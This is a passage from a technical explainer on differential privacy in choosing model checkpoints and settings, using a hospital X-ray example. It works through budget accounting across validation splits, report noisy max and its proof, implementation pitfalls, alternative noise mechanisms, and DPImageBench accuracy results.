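**One person has records in both sets.** If Alice has one X-ray in the training set and another in the validation set, removing her changes both, so her total is $\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_v = 2$. With $a$ X-rays in training and $b$ in validation, it is $a\varepsilon_t + b\varepsilon_v$. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a government agency that computes one private quality score for each hospital in the country from a year of inpatient records. A patient can stay overnight in at most 365 hospitals in a year, so the agency only has to add up the $\varepsilon$ values of the 365 scores with the largest $\varepsilon$, however many hospitals there are.

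The hospital can solve this by splitting by patient, with all of Alice's X-rays on the same side. The max rule then works for whole patients, provided that $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon_v$ each protect everything one patient contributed. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) make the same point about users in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, and they split about 80,000 emails from 148 senders so that no sender's emails fall on both sides.

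**The split depends on the data.** Suppose the hospital puts its 5,000 sharpest X-rays in the validation set. Alice's is very sharp, so adding it pushes another patient Bob's X-ray into the training set. The training set changes by one X-ray (Bob's is added) and the validation set by two (Alice's is added and Bob's is removed), so the total is $\varepsilon_t + 2\varepsilon_v = 3$.

Some common ways of splitting are far worse. If the hospital sorts its X-rays by date and puts every tenth one in the validation set, adding one early X-ray shifts all the later ones by one place. Thousands of patients then move between the training and validation sets, and there is no useful bound on the privacy cost. Tossing a weighted coin for each patient is much safer, because adding Alice then moves nobody else.

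The total also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Suppose the year of an X-ray decides which set it goes into. Under add-or-remove-one, Alice's record is in only one set, so the max rule holds. Under replace-one, a 2024 X-ray in the training set can become a 2025 X-ray in the validation set, which changes both sets. The total becomes $\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_v$, where each term now measures the effect of adding or removing a record. Hartmann and colleagues find the same difference for a company with a separate database for each subsidiary. Each employee works in only one subsidiary, but under replace-one the two largest privacy losses add up. The hospital can avoid this by assigning the first 50,000 positions in a shuffled list to training, so that a replacement record takes the old one's position and stays in the same set.

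Hoefler and colleagues deal with this problem by letting a record change only into another record of the same class. They treat the labels as public, so their main guarantee hides which image someone contributed but not which class it belongs to. That may be fine for satellite photographs, but in a pneumonia dataset the class is the diagnosis, which the guarantee would leave unprotected. They also describe an extension for add-or-remove-one that adds noise to the number of images in each class.

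**The validation set is used more than once.** After choosing a checkpoint, the hospital might use the same 5,000 patients to choose how confident the classifier must be before it reports pneumonia. The privacy parameter for the validation patients then doubles to $2\varepsilon_v$, and the total is $\max(\varepsilon_t, 2\varepsilon_v) = 2$. With $k$ selections, the total is $\max(\varepsilon_t, k\varepsilon_v)$. If the hospital splits the patients into two groups of 2,500 and uses one for each selection, the total goes back to 1, but both choices become less reliable.

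The same formula covers training that responds to validation results. Suppose the hospital makes a noisy check after each of up to 20 epochs and stops when the model no longer improves. A training patient's privacy loss is still at most $\varepsilon_t$, as long as $\varepsilon_t$ covers the longest run the hospital would allow. A validation patient's privacy loss accumulates over as many as 20 checks. Under simple addition, keeping that patient's total within 1 limits each check to 0.05.

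**The final model is trained on all the data.** Once it has chosen its settings, the hospital may want to add the 5,000 validation X-rays to the training data and train again. If the final run has privacy parameter $\varepsilon_r$, the privacy loss is bounded by $\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_r$ for the original training patients and by $\varepsilon_v + \varepsilon_r$ for the validation patients. The total is $\max(\varepsilon_t, \varepsilon_v) + \varepsilon_r$. If all three values are 1, retraining doubles $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 2 in exchange for 10% more training data, which is rarely worthwhile.

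### Splitting the budget or the patients

Developers who want to choose settings and train within a fixed privacy budget can split either the budget or the records between the two steps. Two papers from 2026 show the results of each approach.

Alrawajfeh and colleagues divided the privacy budget when they compared their model, PrivTab, with private logistic regression and a small private neural network. PrivTab learns from simulated tables in advance and classifies new tables without further training. The two simpler methods need a suitable learning rate for each dataset. The researchers first chose the broad settings on eight other datasets. Then, for each new dataset, they split the labelled rows into training and validation sets, trained candidates privately, compared them with a private validation loss, and did a final training run at the chosen learning rate.

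They measured privacy with Gaussian differential privacy, which describes a guarantee by a single number $\mu$. A procedure is $\mu$-GDP if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 from a draw from one with mean $\mu$, both with standard deviation 1. When procedures read the same records, the squares add:

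$$\mu_{\text{total}}^2 = \mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + \dots$$

They set aside $\mu_{\text{sel}} = 0.5\mu$ for choosing the learning rate, including all the candidate runs and their validation scores. The final run got the rest, $\mu_{\text{train}} = \sqrt{1 - 0.25}\,\mu \approx 0.87\mu$. For a total of $\mu = 0.4$, which is an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.6 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, selection gets 0.2 and the final run about 0.35. Setting aside half of $\mu$ therefore reduces the final run's budget by only about 13%. A single release with Gaussian noise would need about 15% more noise, whereas it would need twice as much if the two budgets simply added.

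This is a fair way to compare the methods, since PrivTab has no learning rate to choose and can use its whole privacy budget for predictions. But the search took a lot of computing time. Each of the two simpler methods needed 1,980 final runs, across 33 datasets, six privacy levels and ten splits, and each run needed its own private search first. In total, logistic regression took about 400 GPU hours and the neural network about 130, compared with 30 GPU seconds for PrivTab.

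Chen and colleagues divided the records instead. They wanted to train a model on a mixture of public chest X-ray datasets and then fine-tune it with DP-SGD on a sensitive dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14. Their method uses 10% of the sensitive training images to learn how much weight to give each public dataset, at $\varepsilon = 1$, and fine-tunes on the other 90%, also at $\varepsilon = 1$. An image in the first group can affect the final model only through the noisy weights, so everything after them is post-processing for that image. The total is $\varepsilon = 1$, by the same argument as in the proof above.

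They also tried using all the training images in both steps and dividing the budget, with 0.1 for the weights and 0.9 for fine-tuning. They reported the comparison for one condition, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Dividing the images gave 0.747 and dividing the budget gave 0.740, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.010 over three runs, so the difference is too small to tell which method is better.

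Chen and colleagues had expected the two to be similar. The effect of the noise in each step depends roughly on $1/(\varepsilon n)$, where $n$ is the number of records, and a tenth of the records at $\varepsilon = 1$ gives the same $\varepsilon n$ as all the records at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. So under the max rule, the first step uses some of the records instead of some of the $\varepsilon$, and the noise has about the same effect.

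Another reason to divide the patients is that a model tends to do better on the X-rays it learned from, so scores on the training patients can favour a checkpoint that has memorised them. The weights in Chen and colleagues' method are less prone to this problem because the models they combine never saw the sensitive images.

The data they set aside was worth holding back from fine-tuning. At $\varepsilon = 1$, with one of the two public collections, their method raised the average AUC over 14 conditions by 0.037 compared with giving every public source equal weight, even though the equal-weight version fine-tuned on all the sensitive training images. They also checked whether the weights needed noise by running the first step 2,000 times in each test with and without one target record. Without noise, the true $\varepsilon$ was at least 5.6 in the worst case, even though the output was only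 14 numbers. With noise, the highest lower bound was 0.131, below the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 1.

But their total omits one step. Before fine-tuning, they saved the model after 3, 6 and 9 epochs of training on public data and kept the version with the highest AUC on the sensitive validation images. They mention no noise or privacy cost for this step. The NIH images are already public, so the experiment exposed nobody. But if a hospital did the same with its own patients' images, the patients in the validation set would have no finite $\varepsilon$, and a published total of 1 would be wrong.

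## Report noisy max, step by step

To choose among its 20 checkpoints by report noisy max, the hospital takes three steps:

1. Count. For each checkpoint $i$, it counts the validation X-rays that the checkpoint classifies correctly. Call this number $c_i$.
2. Add noise. It draws a separate random number $r_i$ for each checkpoint from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$ and adds it to $c_i$.
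3. Release the winner. It announces which checkpoint has the largest $c_i + r_i$, and keeps all the counts, noisy or exact, to itself.

A Laplace distribution with scale $b$ has density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|x|/b}$, which peaks at zero and falls by the same factor with each equal step away from it. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is between −1 and 1 X-rays about 63% of the time and more than 5 X-rays from zero less than 1% of the time.

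Gong and colleagues use this procedure in DPImageBench, where they call it Noisy SenV, to choose among checkpoints of classifiers trained on synthetic images. They give the selection the same $\varepsilon$ as the training, so by the max rule the selection doesn't raise the total $\varepsilon$.

### Why the choice is private

Let $V$ be the validation set without Alice's X-ray and $V'$ the same set with it. Adding her X-ray raises $c_i$ by 1 if checkpoint $i$ classifies it correctly and otherwise leaves $c_i$ unchanged.

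Pick any checkpoint $i$, and suppose the hospital has already drawn the noise for the other 19. Let $m$ be the highest noisy count among those 19. Checkpoint $i$ wins if

$$r_i > m - c_i.$$

Exact ties have probability zero because Laplace noise is continuous. With the other noise fixed, the result depends only on whether one random number exceeds a threshold.

Adding Alice's X-ray raises each of the other 19 noisy counts by 0 or 1, so it raises $m$ by something between 0 and 1. It also raises $c_i$ by 0 or 1. The threshold $m - c_i$ therefore moves by at most 1, up or down. The Laplace density at $x + 1$ is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times the density at $x$, so for every $t$,

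$$\Pr[r_i > t + 1] \ge e^{-\varepsilon} \Pr[r_i > t].$$

So Alice's X-ray can change the probability that checkpoint $i$ wins by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This is true whatever noise the other checkpoints got, and the hospital draws that noise from the same distribution with or without Alice. It is therefore also true on average:

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \Pr[i \text{ wins} \mid V] \le \Pr[i \text{ wins} \mid V'] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[i \text{ wins} \mid V].$$

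Adding these probabilities over any set of checkpoints gives the definition of differential privacy, with $\delta = 0$. *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) contains a computer-checked version of the argument. The proof is about 1,000 lines long, partly because it must cover every possible position of the winner in the list.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of checkpoints. With 200 checkpoints, $m$ is the highest of 199 noisy counts instead of 19, but one X-ray still changes it by at most 1.

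Simple addition gives a much larger privacy loss of $20\varepsilon$, because each noisy count is $\varepsilon$-DP on its own and Alice's X-ray can change all 20. That total is right for publishing all 20 noisy counts, but the hospital publishes only the winner. The lecture notes *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max* (Smith, 2023) give the example of approval voting, where people can vote for as many candidates as they like. Similarly, each X-ray counts as a vote for every checkpoint that classifies it correctly. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, publishing the tallies of 100 candidates takes Laplace noise of scale 200, but scale 2 is enough to announce only the winner, regardless of the number of candidates.

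Choosing the best of ten private training runs can still result in a privacy loss of $10\varepsilon$ for the training patients, because their data can do more to the scores than shift them by 0 or 1. Liu and Talwar point out that the argument for Laplace noise depends on the noise being Laplace, not just on each score being $\varepsilon$-DP.

### When the noise has to be twice as large

Under add-or-remove-one, the threshold moves by at most 1 because all the counts that change move in the same direction. Under replace-one, Alice's X-ray replaces another patient's, so one checkpoint can gain a correct answer while another loses one. The threshold can then move by 2, so the hospital needs noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$.

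Suppose checkpoint B classifies two more X-rays correctly than checkpoint A. The hospital replaces an X-ray that only B classifies correctly with Alice's, which only A classifies correctly, so the two checkpoints tie. With noise of scale 1, the probability that A wins rises from 0.135 to 0.5, a factor of 3.69, which is more than the $e \approx 2.72$ that 1-DP allows. With noise of scale 2, the probability rises from 0.276 to 0.5, a factor of 1.81.

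Published versions of the algorithm use different noise scales. Gong and colleagues use $1/\varepsilon$, while *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) and *CheckDP* (2020), two papers on software that tests privacy claims, use $2/\varepsilon$. Both scales are correct for their setting, since the larger one covers any scores that a person can change by up to 1 in either direction. In *Detecting Violations*, statistical tests of the $2/\varepsilon$ version at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 0.7 and 1.5 found evidence of a violation only at values slightly below the claimed $\varepsilon$. The noise therefore can't be reduced much for such general scores.

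Gong and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as differing by one image added, removed or replaced. Their noise gives the stated $\varepsilon$ when an image is added or removed, but only a weaker guarantee of $2\varepsilon$ when one is replaced. They also say that every replace-one method in their benchmark can be converted to add-or-remove-one, and their noise scale is correct under that definition.

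The direction in which scores move matters for other scores too. Let $q_i$ be any score for checkpoint $i$, and define

$$R = \max_{V, V'} \left[ \max_i \big(q_i(V') - q_i(V)\big) - \min_i \big(q_i(V') - q_i(V)\big) \right].$$

$R$ is the most that one record can help one checkpoint relative to another. The same proof shows that noise of scale $R/\varepsilon$ is always enough. Ding, Kifer and colleagues (2021), in *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise*, note that a range of this kind can be used directly in the proof for noisy max. For counts of correct answers, $R$ is 1 under add-or-remove-one and 2 under replace-one. If the hospital gave a checkpoint +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, $R$ would be 2 even under add-or-remove-one, because Alice's X-ray could add 1 to A's score and subtract 1 from B's.

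If we know only that each score has sensitivity $\Delta$, the safe choice is $R = 2\Delta$. The proofs in *Permute-and-Flip* (McKenna and Sheldon, 2020) use the same worst case, in which one score rises by $\Delta$ and all the others fall by $\Delta$. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which candidate is selected, so this is equivalent to raising that one score by $2\Delta$.

### Alice's tie with noise

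Without Alice's X-ray, A and B each have 4,511 correct answers, and with it A leads by one. The exact comparison gave her away with certainty. With Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$, the probability that a checkpoint wins when it is $d \ge 0$ answers behind its only rival is

$$\frac{1}{2} e^{-\varepsilon d}\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon d}{2}\right).$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, adding Alice raises A's probability of winning from 0.50 to about 0.72 and lowers B's from 0.50 to about 0.28. The ratios are $0.724/0.5 \approx 1.45$ for A and $0.5/0.276 \approx 1.81$ for B, both below $e$.

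An observer who starts with a 50% probability that Alice is in the set, and knows everything else, would raise it to 59% after seeing A win or lower it to 36% after seeing B win. The definition would allow a rise to as much as 73% or a fall to as little as 27%.

The ratios are closer to $e$ for unlikely results. If B leads by ten without Alice and by nine with her, A wins about once in 7,300 tries without her and once in 2,900 with her, a ratio of 2.49. The hospital can't reduce the noise just because the ratios for a near-tie are lower.

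### Mistakes that break the guarantee

The easiest mistake is to publish the scores as well. A paper about the classifier might plot validation accuracy after each epoch. If the plot shows the exact values, it undoes all the protection.

Publishing the winner's noisy count is also a mistake. Suppose each of the 20 checkpoints has 4,511 correct answers without Alice's X-ray and also classifies hers correctly. Without her X-ray, the highest noisy count is below 4,511 only if all 20 noise values are negative, which happens about once in a million runs. With it, all 20 must be below −1, which at $\varepsilon = 1$ is $e^{20}$ times less likely. Releasing this number therefore brings back the full privacy loss of 20. A guarantee with a small $\delta$ could partly allow for such a rare event, but the selection would no longer be 1-DP.

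According to *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017), earlier versions of report noisy max also returned the winning noisy score, until people found subtle errors in the privacy proof. The test cases in *CheckDP* include a similar faulty version, "Bad Noisy Max", which returns the highest noisy score instead of the winner's index.

The hospital can, however, publish the gap between the winner's noisy count and the runner-up's with no additional privacy loss, as Ding and colleagues explain. In the proof above, we can replace "$r_i$ exceeds the threshold" with "$r_i$ exceeds the threshold by exactly $g$", and the same bound applies. The gap gives a rough idea of how close the top two counts were. To publish an estimate of the winner's actual count, the hospital has to add fresh Laplace noise to that count, and this second release adds to the privacy loss.

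Reusing noise also breaks the guarantee. If the hospital draws one random number and adds it to all 20 counts, their order doesn't change, so the checkpoint with the highest exact count always wins. If it fixes the random seed, so that every monthly selection uses the same 20 noise values, the choice depends only on the patients' data. If the winner then changes from B to A when the checkpoints are the same and the only change to the data is the addition of Alice's X-ray, an observer can be certain that her X-ray caused the change.

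The hospital also can't keep redrawing until it gets a result it likes. If it knows that A has the highest exact count and repeats step 2 until A wins, it has made an exact selection. A more innocent version is to run the selection 100 times and keep the checkpoint that wins most often. In the example of Alice's tie, the probability that B wins more than half the draws is about 46% without her and less than one in a million with her. Each draw adds to the privacy loss, so 100 draws at $\varepsilon = 1$ can bring the total $\varepsilon$ to as much as 100.

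Selecting in two stages can cause the same problem. If the hospital first drops every checkpoint with less than 85% validation accuracy and then runs noisy max on the rest, one patient's record can change which checkpoints remain. The hospital must either fix the list of candidates before anyone looks at the validation data or add noise to the first cut and give it its own privacy budget.

Even correct pseudocode can lose its privacy guarantee when implemented, because computers round numbers. *Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy* (2019) describes two classes of attack on simple implementations of the exponential mechanism, a closely related method. Rounding errors let an attacker tell two neighbouring databases apart with high probability. Since the number of correct answers is always whole, the hospital can draw whole-number noise from the discrete Laplace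 distribution and break ties in favour of the lower-numbered checkpoint. The proof then works the same way. Using an established privacy library is still safer than writing new code.

### Scores other than accuracy

Accuracy is easy to handle because each patient changes the number of correct answers by at most one. Developers often prefer the validation loss, which also measures how confident the model is. For checkpoint $i$ and X-ray $x$, the usual loss is $\ell_i(x) = -\log p_i(x)$, where $p_i(x)$ is the probability the checkpoint gives to the correct diagnosis. The loss is about 20.7 when that probability is one in a billion, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The total loss therefore has unbounded sensitivity, and no finite amount of Laplace noise is enough to guarantee differential privacy.

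The remedy is to clip each patient's loss at a fixed limit $L$ before adding:

$$s_i = \sum_{x \in V} \min\big(\ell_i(x),\ L\big).$$

Now one patient adds between 0 and $L$ to every checkpoint's total. Under add-or-remove-one, the totals all move in the same direction, so the hospital adds Laplace noise of scale $L/\varepsilon$ and picks the smallest result. Under replace-one, the noise scale must be $2L/\varepsilon$. With $L = 4$, the score treats all probabilities below 1.8% alike, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise has scale 4 under add-or-remove-one. A lower $L$ requires less noise but hides more of the difference between mild and confident errors.

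The hospital has to clip each patient's loss before averaging. If it clipped only the average, one terrible prediction could raise that average from 0.3 to the cap of 4, a change of 3.7. Clipping each loss first would limit the change to $4/5{,}000$, or 0.0008. The hospital also has to choose the limit $L$ without using the validation set. If it set $L$ to the largest loss that any validation patient produced, the noise would depend on that patient.

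Some measures, such as AUC, compare patients with one another, so no patient has a separate contribution to clip. AUC depends on how a model ranks every patient with a condition against every patient without it. Suppose the validation set has 50 patients with pneumonia and 4,950 without. One more pneumonia patient adds 4,950 comparisons and can change the AUC by up to about 0.02, but can change accuracy by only 0.0002.

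To select by AUC, the hospital can count the pairs that each checkpoint ranks correctly. The total number of pairs is the same for every checkpoint, so this count ranks the checkpoints in the same order as AUC. If the hospital caps the set at 5,000 patients in advance, one more patient adds between 0 and 5,000 correct pairs to each checkpoint's count, and noise of scale $5{,}000/\varepsilon$ is enough under add-or-remove-one. With 50 pneumonia patients there are 247,500 pairs, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise amounts to about 0.02 of AUC. With 2,500 patients in each group it would be about 0.0008. AUC is therefore a poor choice for private selection when the condition is rare, even though doctors tend to prefer it to accuracy in that case.

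The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which developers use to judge image generators, is harder still. To compute it, they run real and synthetic images through a neural network, fit a multivariate Gaussian to the features of each set, and measure the distance between the two Gaussians. A single unusual real image can affect the mean and every entry of the covariance matrix, and the distance depends on both in a complicated way, so adding noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ to an FID score is not justified. A hospital could clip each image's features, release a noisy mean and covariance once, and then compute FID for any number of generators as post-processing, though such a large matrix would need a lot of noise.

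### Other kinds of noise

The oldest alternative to Laplace noise is the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. It picks checkpoint $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\varepsilon q_i/R)$, or $\exp(\varepsilon q_i/2\Delta)$ in the usual textbook form. This is the same as report noisy max with noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

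Permute-and-flip is a newer method from McKenna and Sheldon. It goes through the checkpoints in random order, flips a biased coin for each one, and picks the first whose coin lands heads. The coin for a checkpoint $d$ correct answers behind the best lands heads with probability $e^{-\varepsilon d/R}$. The method always finishes because the best checkpoint's coin always lands heads.

Ding and colleagues proved that permute-and-flip gives exactly the same probabilities as noisy max with noise from an exponential distribution, which is never negative. The names are easy to mix up, and Ding and colleagues mention sources that wrongly equated exponential noise with the exponential mechanism. Smith's notes have a different slip, and give Laplace noise as the equivalent of permute-and-flip. The case of Alice's tie is enough to tell the three apart. For $\varepsilon = 1$ under add-or-remove-one,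 all with scale 1:

| Method | Noise | Chance of A without Alice | Chance of A with Alice | Larger of the two ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard noisy max | Laplace | 0.50 | 0.724 | 1.81 |
| Exponential mechanism | Gumbel | 0.50 | 0.731 | 1.86 |
| Permute-and-flip | Exponential | 0.50 | 0.816 | 2.72 |

Permute-and-flip picks the better checkpoint more often because it uses all of the allowed ratio, $e$. McKenna and Sheldon proved that its expected error is never higher than the exponential mechanism's and can be as low as half of it. One way to run the exponential mechanism is to draw candidates at random and flip the same coins, but return each rejected candidate to the pool. Permute-and-flip removes rejected candidates, so a bad one can be drawn only once. With a very large pool, the same candidate rarely comes up twice anyway, and in the worst cases McKenna and Sheldon analysed,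 the advantage shrinks as the number of candidates grows. But in their experiments on real scores, the error was still close to half the exponential mechanism's at useful values of $\varepsilon$.

For a single selection, then, permute-and-flip is the best of the three. The exponential mechanism is better for a long series of selections on the same patients, because its privacy losses add up more slowly. Rogers and Steinke (2021) explain in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* that the logarithms of its probability ratios always fit in an interval of length $\varepsilon$, whereas $\varepsilon$-DP alone allows any values from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. In the table, the logarithms for the exponential mechanism are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, 1 apart. For permute-and-flip they are 0.49 and −1, 1.49 apart.

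The narrower interval gives a smaller $\rho$ in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a form of RDP in which the Rényi divergence is at most $\rho\alpha$ at every order $\alpha$. For an exponential-mechanism selection, $\rho$ is at most $\varepsilon^2/8$, compared with $\varepsilon^2/2$ for $\varepsilon$-DP methods in general. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, derived the exact worst case for methods with the narrower interval, which is 0.123 at $\varepsilon = 1$. For $\varepsilon$-DP methods in general, they cite an earlier exact bound by Steinke, which gives 0.462 at the same $\varepsilon$.

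Over 100 selections at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each, addition gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 10. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the general zCDP bound gives about 5.8, and the bound for the exponential mechanism gives about 2.8. The exponential mechanism also has a simple formula for its selection probabilities, which helps when there are too many candidates to list. Neither advantage matters much to a hospital that makes a single choice among 20 checkpoints.

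Gaussian noise is a weaker choice for a single selection. Its tail falls off faster and faster, so the ratio between $\Pr[r_i > t]$ and $\Pr[r_i > t + 1]$ has no upper limit, and the proof works only with a $\delta$. Koskela, Redberg and Wang (2024), in *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection*, bound this $\delta$ by the number of candidates times the $\delta$ for a single noisy score. For $k$ checkpoints, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and scores that one person can change by up to 1 in either direction, they get

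$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{2}{\sigma}\sqrt{2 \log \frac{k}{\delta}}.$$

When all the scores move in the same direction, the sensitivity is 1 instead of 2, and the bound becomes $\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$. For 20 checkpoints, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the noise must have a standard deviation of about 5.9 correct answers, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise. The required standard deviation also grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, reaching about 6.6 for 2,000.

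Gaussian noise makes more sense if the hospital wants to publish every checkpoint's score. One patient can change $k$ counts by 1 each, so Laplace noise has to grow in proportion to $k$, but Gaussian noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. Publishing 200 counts at $\varepsilon = 1$ would require a standard deviation of about 283 with Laplace noise, or 76 with Gaussian noise at $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The hospital could then pick the highest noisy count without further privacy loss, since that is post-processing.

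## What private checkpoint selection costs in accuracy

Report noisy max sometimes picks a checkpoint that is less accurate than the best one. Gong and colleagues measured this loss in DPImageBench (CCS 2025), where their private choice scored on average about one percentage point below the usual non-private choice. The noise can account for only a small part of that gap, because with a validation set of several thousand images, the noise lowers accuracy very little unless $\varepsilon$ is well below 1.

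### Four ways to choose a classifier

DPImageBench compares twelve methods for generating synthetic images under DP. Gong and colleagues used each method to train an image generator on each of seven sensitive datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes), EuroSAT (satellite images), CelebA (celebrities' faces) and Camelyon (lymph node tissue). They generated 60,000 synthetic images with each generator, trained ordinary classifiers on them, and measured the classifiers' accuracy on real test images.

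The classifiers trained for up to 200 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and for 50 on the others. The best stopping point depends on the data, because too little training leaves a classifier weak and too much makes it overfit. Gong and colleagues compared four rules for choosing a checkpoint and checked which rule each of the twelve methods had used in its original evaluation.

| Rule | How it picks the classifier | Satisfies DP | Avoids bias | Earlier methods that used it |
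|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed epoch | Stops at an epoch set in advance | Yes | Marked "no" | 3 |
| Sensitive test set | Highest accuracy on the real test images | No | No | 5 |
| Synthetic images | Highest accuracy on synthetic images | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Noisy SenV | Report noisy max on separate real images | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The remaining two methods had no public code. Of the ten that could be checked, five had published accuracies from the only rule that is both biased and not private.

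The "no" for the fixed epoch is odd, because the test accuracy is an unbiased estimate for that checkpoint if the experimenter sets the epoch before seeing any test result. In the text, Gong and colleagues object instead that an epoch set in advance may not be the best. The "no" would be fair if people had chosen their "predetermined" epoch by looking at earlier test results, which is easy to do and hard for a reader to detect.

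Scoring classifiers on synthetic images is post-processing, and the developer doesn't have to hold back any real images for validation. But a classifier can do well on the generator's images and badly on real ones.

Noisy SenV avoids that risk by using real images, without increasing the total $\varepsilon$ under the max rule. That total does not include any privacy loss from tuning the generators.

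### The measured drop

Gong and colleagues take the highest test accuracy that any checkpoint reached as their baseline, and report how far each private rule falls below it. These are the averages over methods and datasets, in percentage points:

| Rule | Drop at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Drop at $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy SenV | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Synthetic images | 4.48 | 3.00 |

Noisy SenV is clearly the better private rule on these figures. A developer who validates on synthetic images could also train on the real validation images, but a training set about a tenth larger is unlikely to close the three-point gap.

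Some of the accuracy drops from selecting on synthetic images are much larger than the average. DP-Kernel adds noise to the generator's training loss. On EuroSAT at $\varepsilon = 1$, its best classifier reached 48.2% test accuracy, and the classifier that did best on synthetic images scored 21.2 points lower. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the best classifier reached 47.9%, and the gap was 24.9 points. Noisy SenV reached 50.2% at both values of $\varepsilon$, which is 2.0 and 2.3 points above the 48.2% and 47.9% baselines.

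DP-Kernel's satellite images were poor, which probably explains the failure. At $\varepsilon = 10$, only 5% of them closely resembled any real image by Gong and colleagues' measure, and only 1% of the real images had a close synthetic counterpart. Accuracy on such images is a poor guide to accuracy on real ones. For PDP-Diffusion, which first trains its generator on public images, the two shares were 57% and 61%, and synthetic validation did not reduce accuracy on EuroSAT at that $\varepsilon$. Synthetic validation therefore works when the generator is good, but a developer can't easily check that without going back to the real data.

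Replacing test-set selection with Noisy SenV changes which method is most accurate in only one of the 14 combinations of dataset and $\varepsilon$. In that case, Camelyon at $\varepsilon = 10$, PDP-Diffusion leads DP-LoRA by 87.6% to 87.1% with test-set selection but trails it by 84.8% to 87.0% with Noisy SenV. Earlier papers that selected on the test set therefore probably overstated their methods' accuracy more than they misjudged which method was best.

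### What the noise alone can cost

We can work out how much accuracy the noise can cost without running any experiment. Suppose there are $k$ checkpoints. Let $c_*$ be the highest exact count of correct answers and $r_*$ the noise added to it, and let $j$ be the checkpoint that wins after the noise. Since $j$ wins, $c_j + r_j \ge c_* + r_*$, and therefore

$$c_* - c_j \le r_j - r_*.$$

The winner can fall short of the best only by as much as its own noise exceeds the best checkpoint's noise. Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ is more than $t$ away from zero with probability $e^{-\varepsilon t}$, so the chance that any of the $k$ noise values is that large is at most $k e^{-\varepsilon t}$. This equals $\beta$ when $t = \ln(k/\beta)/\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1 - \beta$, then, every noise value is within $t$ of zero and

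$$c_* - c_j \le \frac{2 \ln(k/\beta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 200 checkpoints and 95% confidence ($\beta = 0.05$), the bound gives the following figures. The last two columns are in percentage points of validation accuracy.

| $\varepsilon$ | Shortfall in correct answers, at most | On 5,000 images | On EuroSAT's 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 16.6 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 82.9 | 1.66 | 4.15 |

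The shortfall in correct answers doesn't depend on the size of the validation set, so the loss in accuracy shrinks as the set grows. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise can lower accuracy by a third of a percentage point with 5,000 validation images. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ on EuroSAT, the loss could be larger than most published improvements.

Gong and colleagues don't state how many checkpoints they compared. If they saved one per epoch, there were up to 200 for the CIFAR datasets and 50 for the others. The bound grows only logarithmically with this number. At $\varepsilon = 1$, going from 50 checkpoints to 200 adds 2.8 correct answers to the bound. Pooling three classifier designs with 200 checkpoints each would add another 2.2.

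The bound is also pessimistic because it allows for noise that sharply lowers the best checkpoint's score and sharply raises a worse one's, and both together are rarer than either alone. The earlier formula for two checkpoints, $\frac{1}{2}e^{-\varepsilon d}(1 + \varepsilon d/2)$, gives the exact chance that a checkpoint $d$ answers behind the best one scores higher after noise is added. Multiplying this chance by the number of other checkpoints, 199, gives a tighter bound of 9.3 correct answers at $\varepsilon = 1$, or 0.19 points on 5,000 images. The average shortfall is at most about 7 answers, or 0.14 points. Permute-and-flip would lower the 9.3-answer bound to 7.6.

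Even these figures assume an unfavourable set of scores. The noise can reduce accuracy substantially only if many checkpoints are far enough behind the best to matter but close enough for the noise to rank one of them first. In an ordinary training run, many late checkpoints have nearly equal scores, so choosing the wrong one of those hardly reduces accuracy.

### Why the measured drop is larger

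The noise bound is far below the drop that Gong and colleagues measured. The next table compares them for each dataset. The bound assumes one checkpoint per epoch and 95% confidence. Each drop is an average over 13 rows of results, two of which are for versions of the same method. All figures except the set sizes are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Validation images | Noise at most, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Drop, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Noise at most, $\varepsilon = 10$ | Drop, $\varepsilon = 10$ |
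|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 0.28 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 5,000 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
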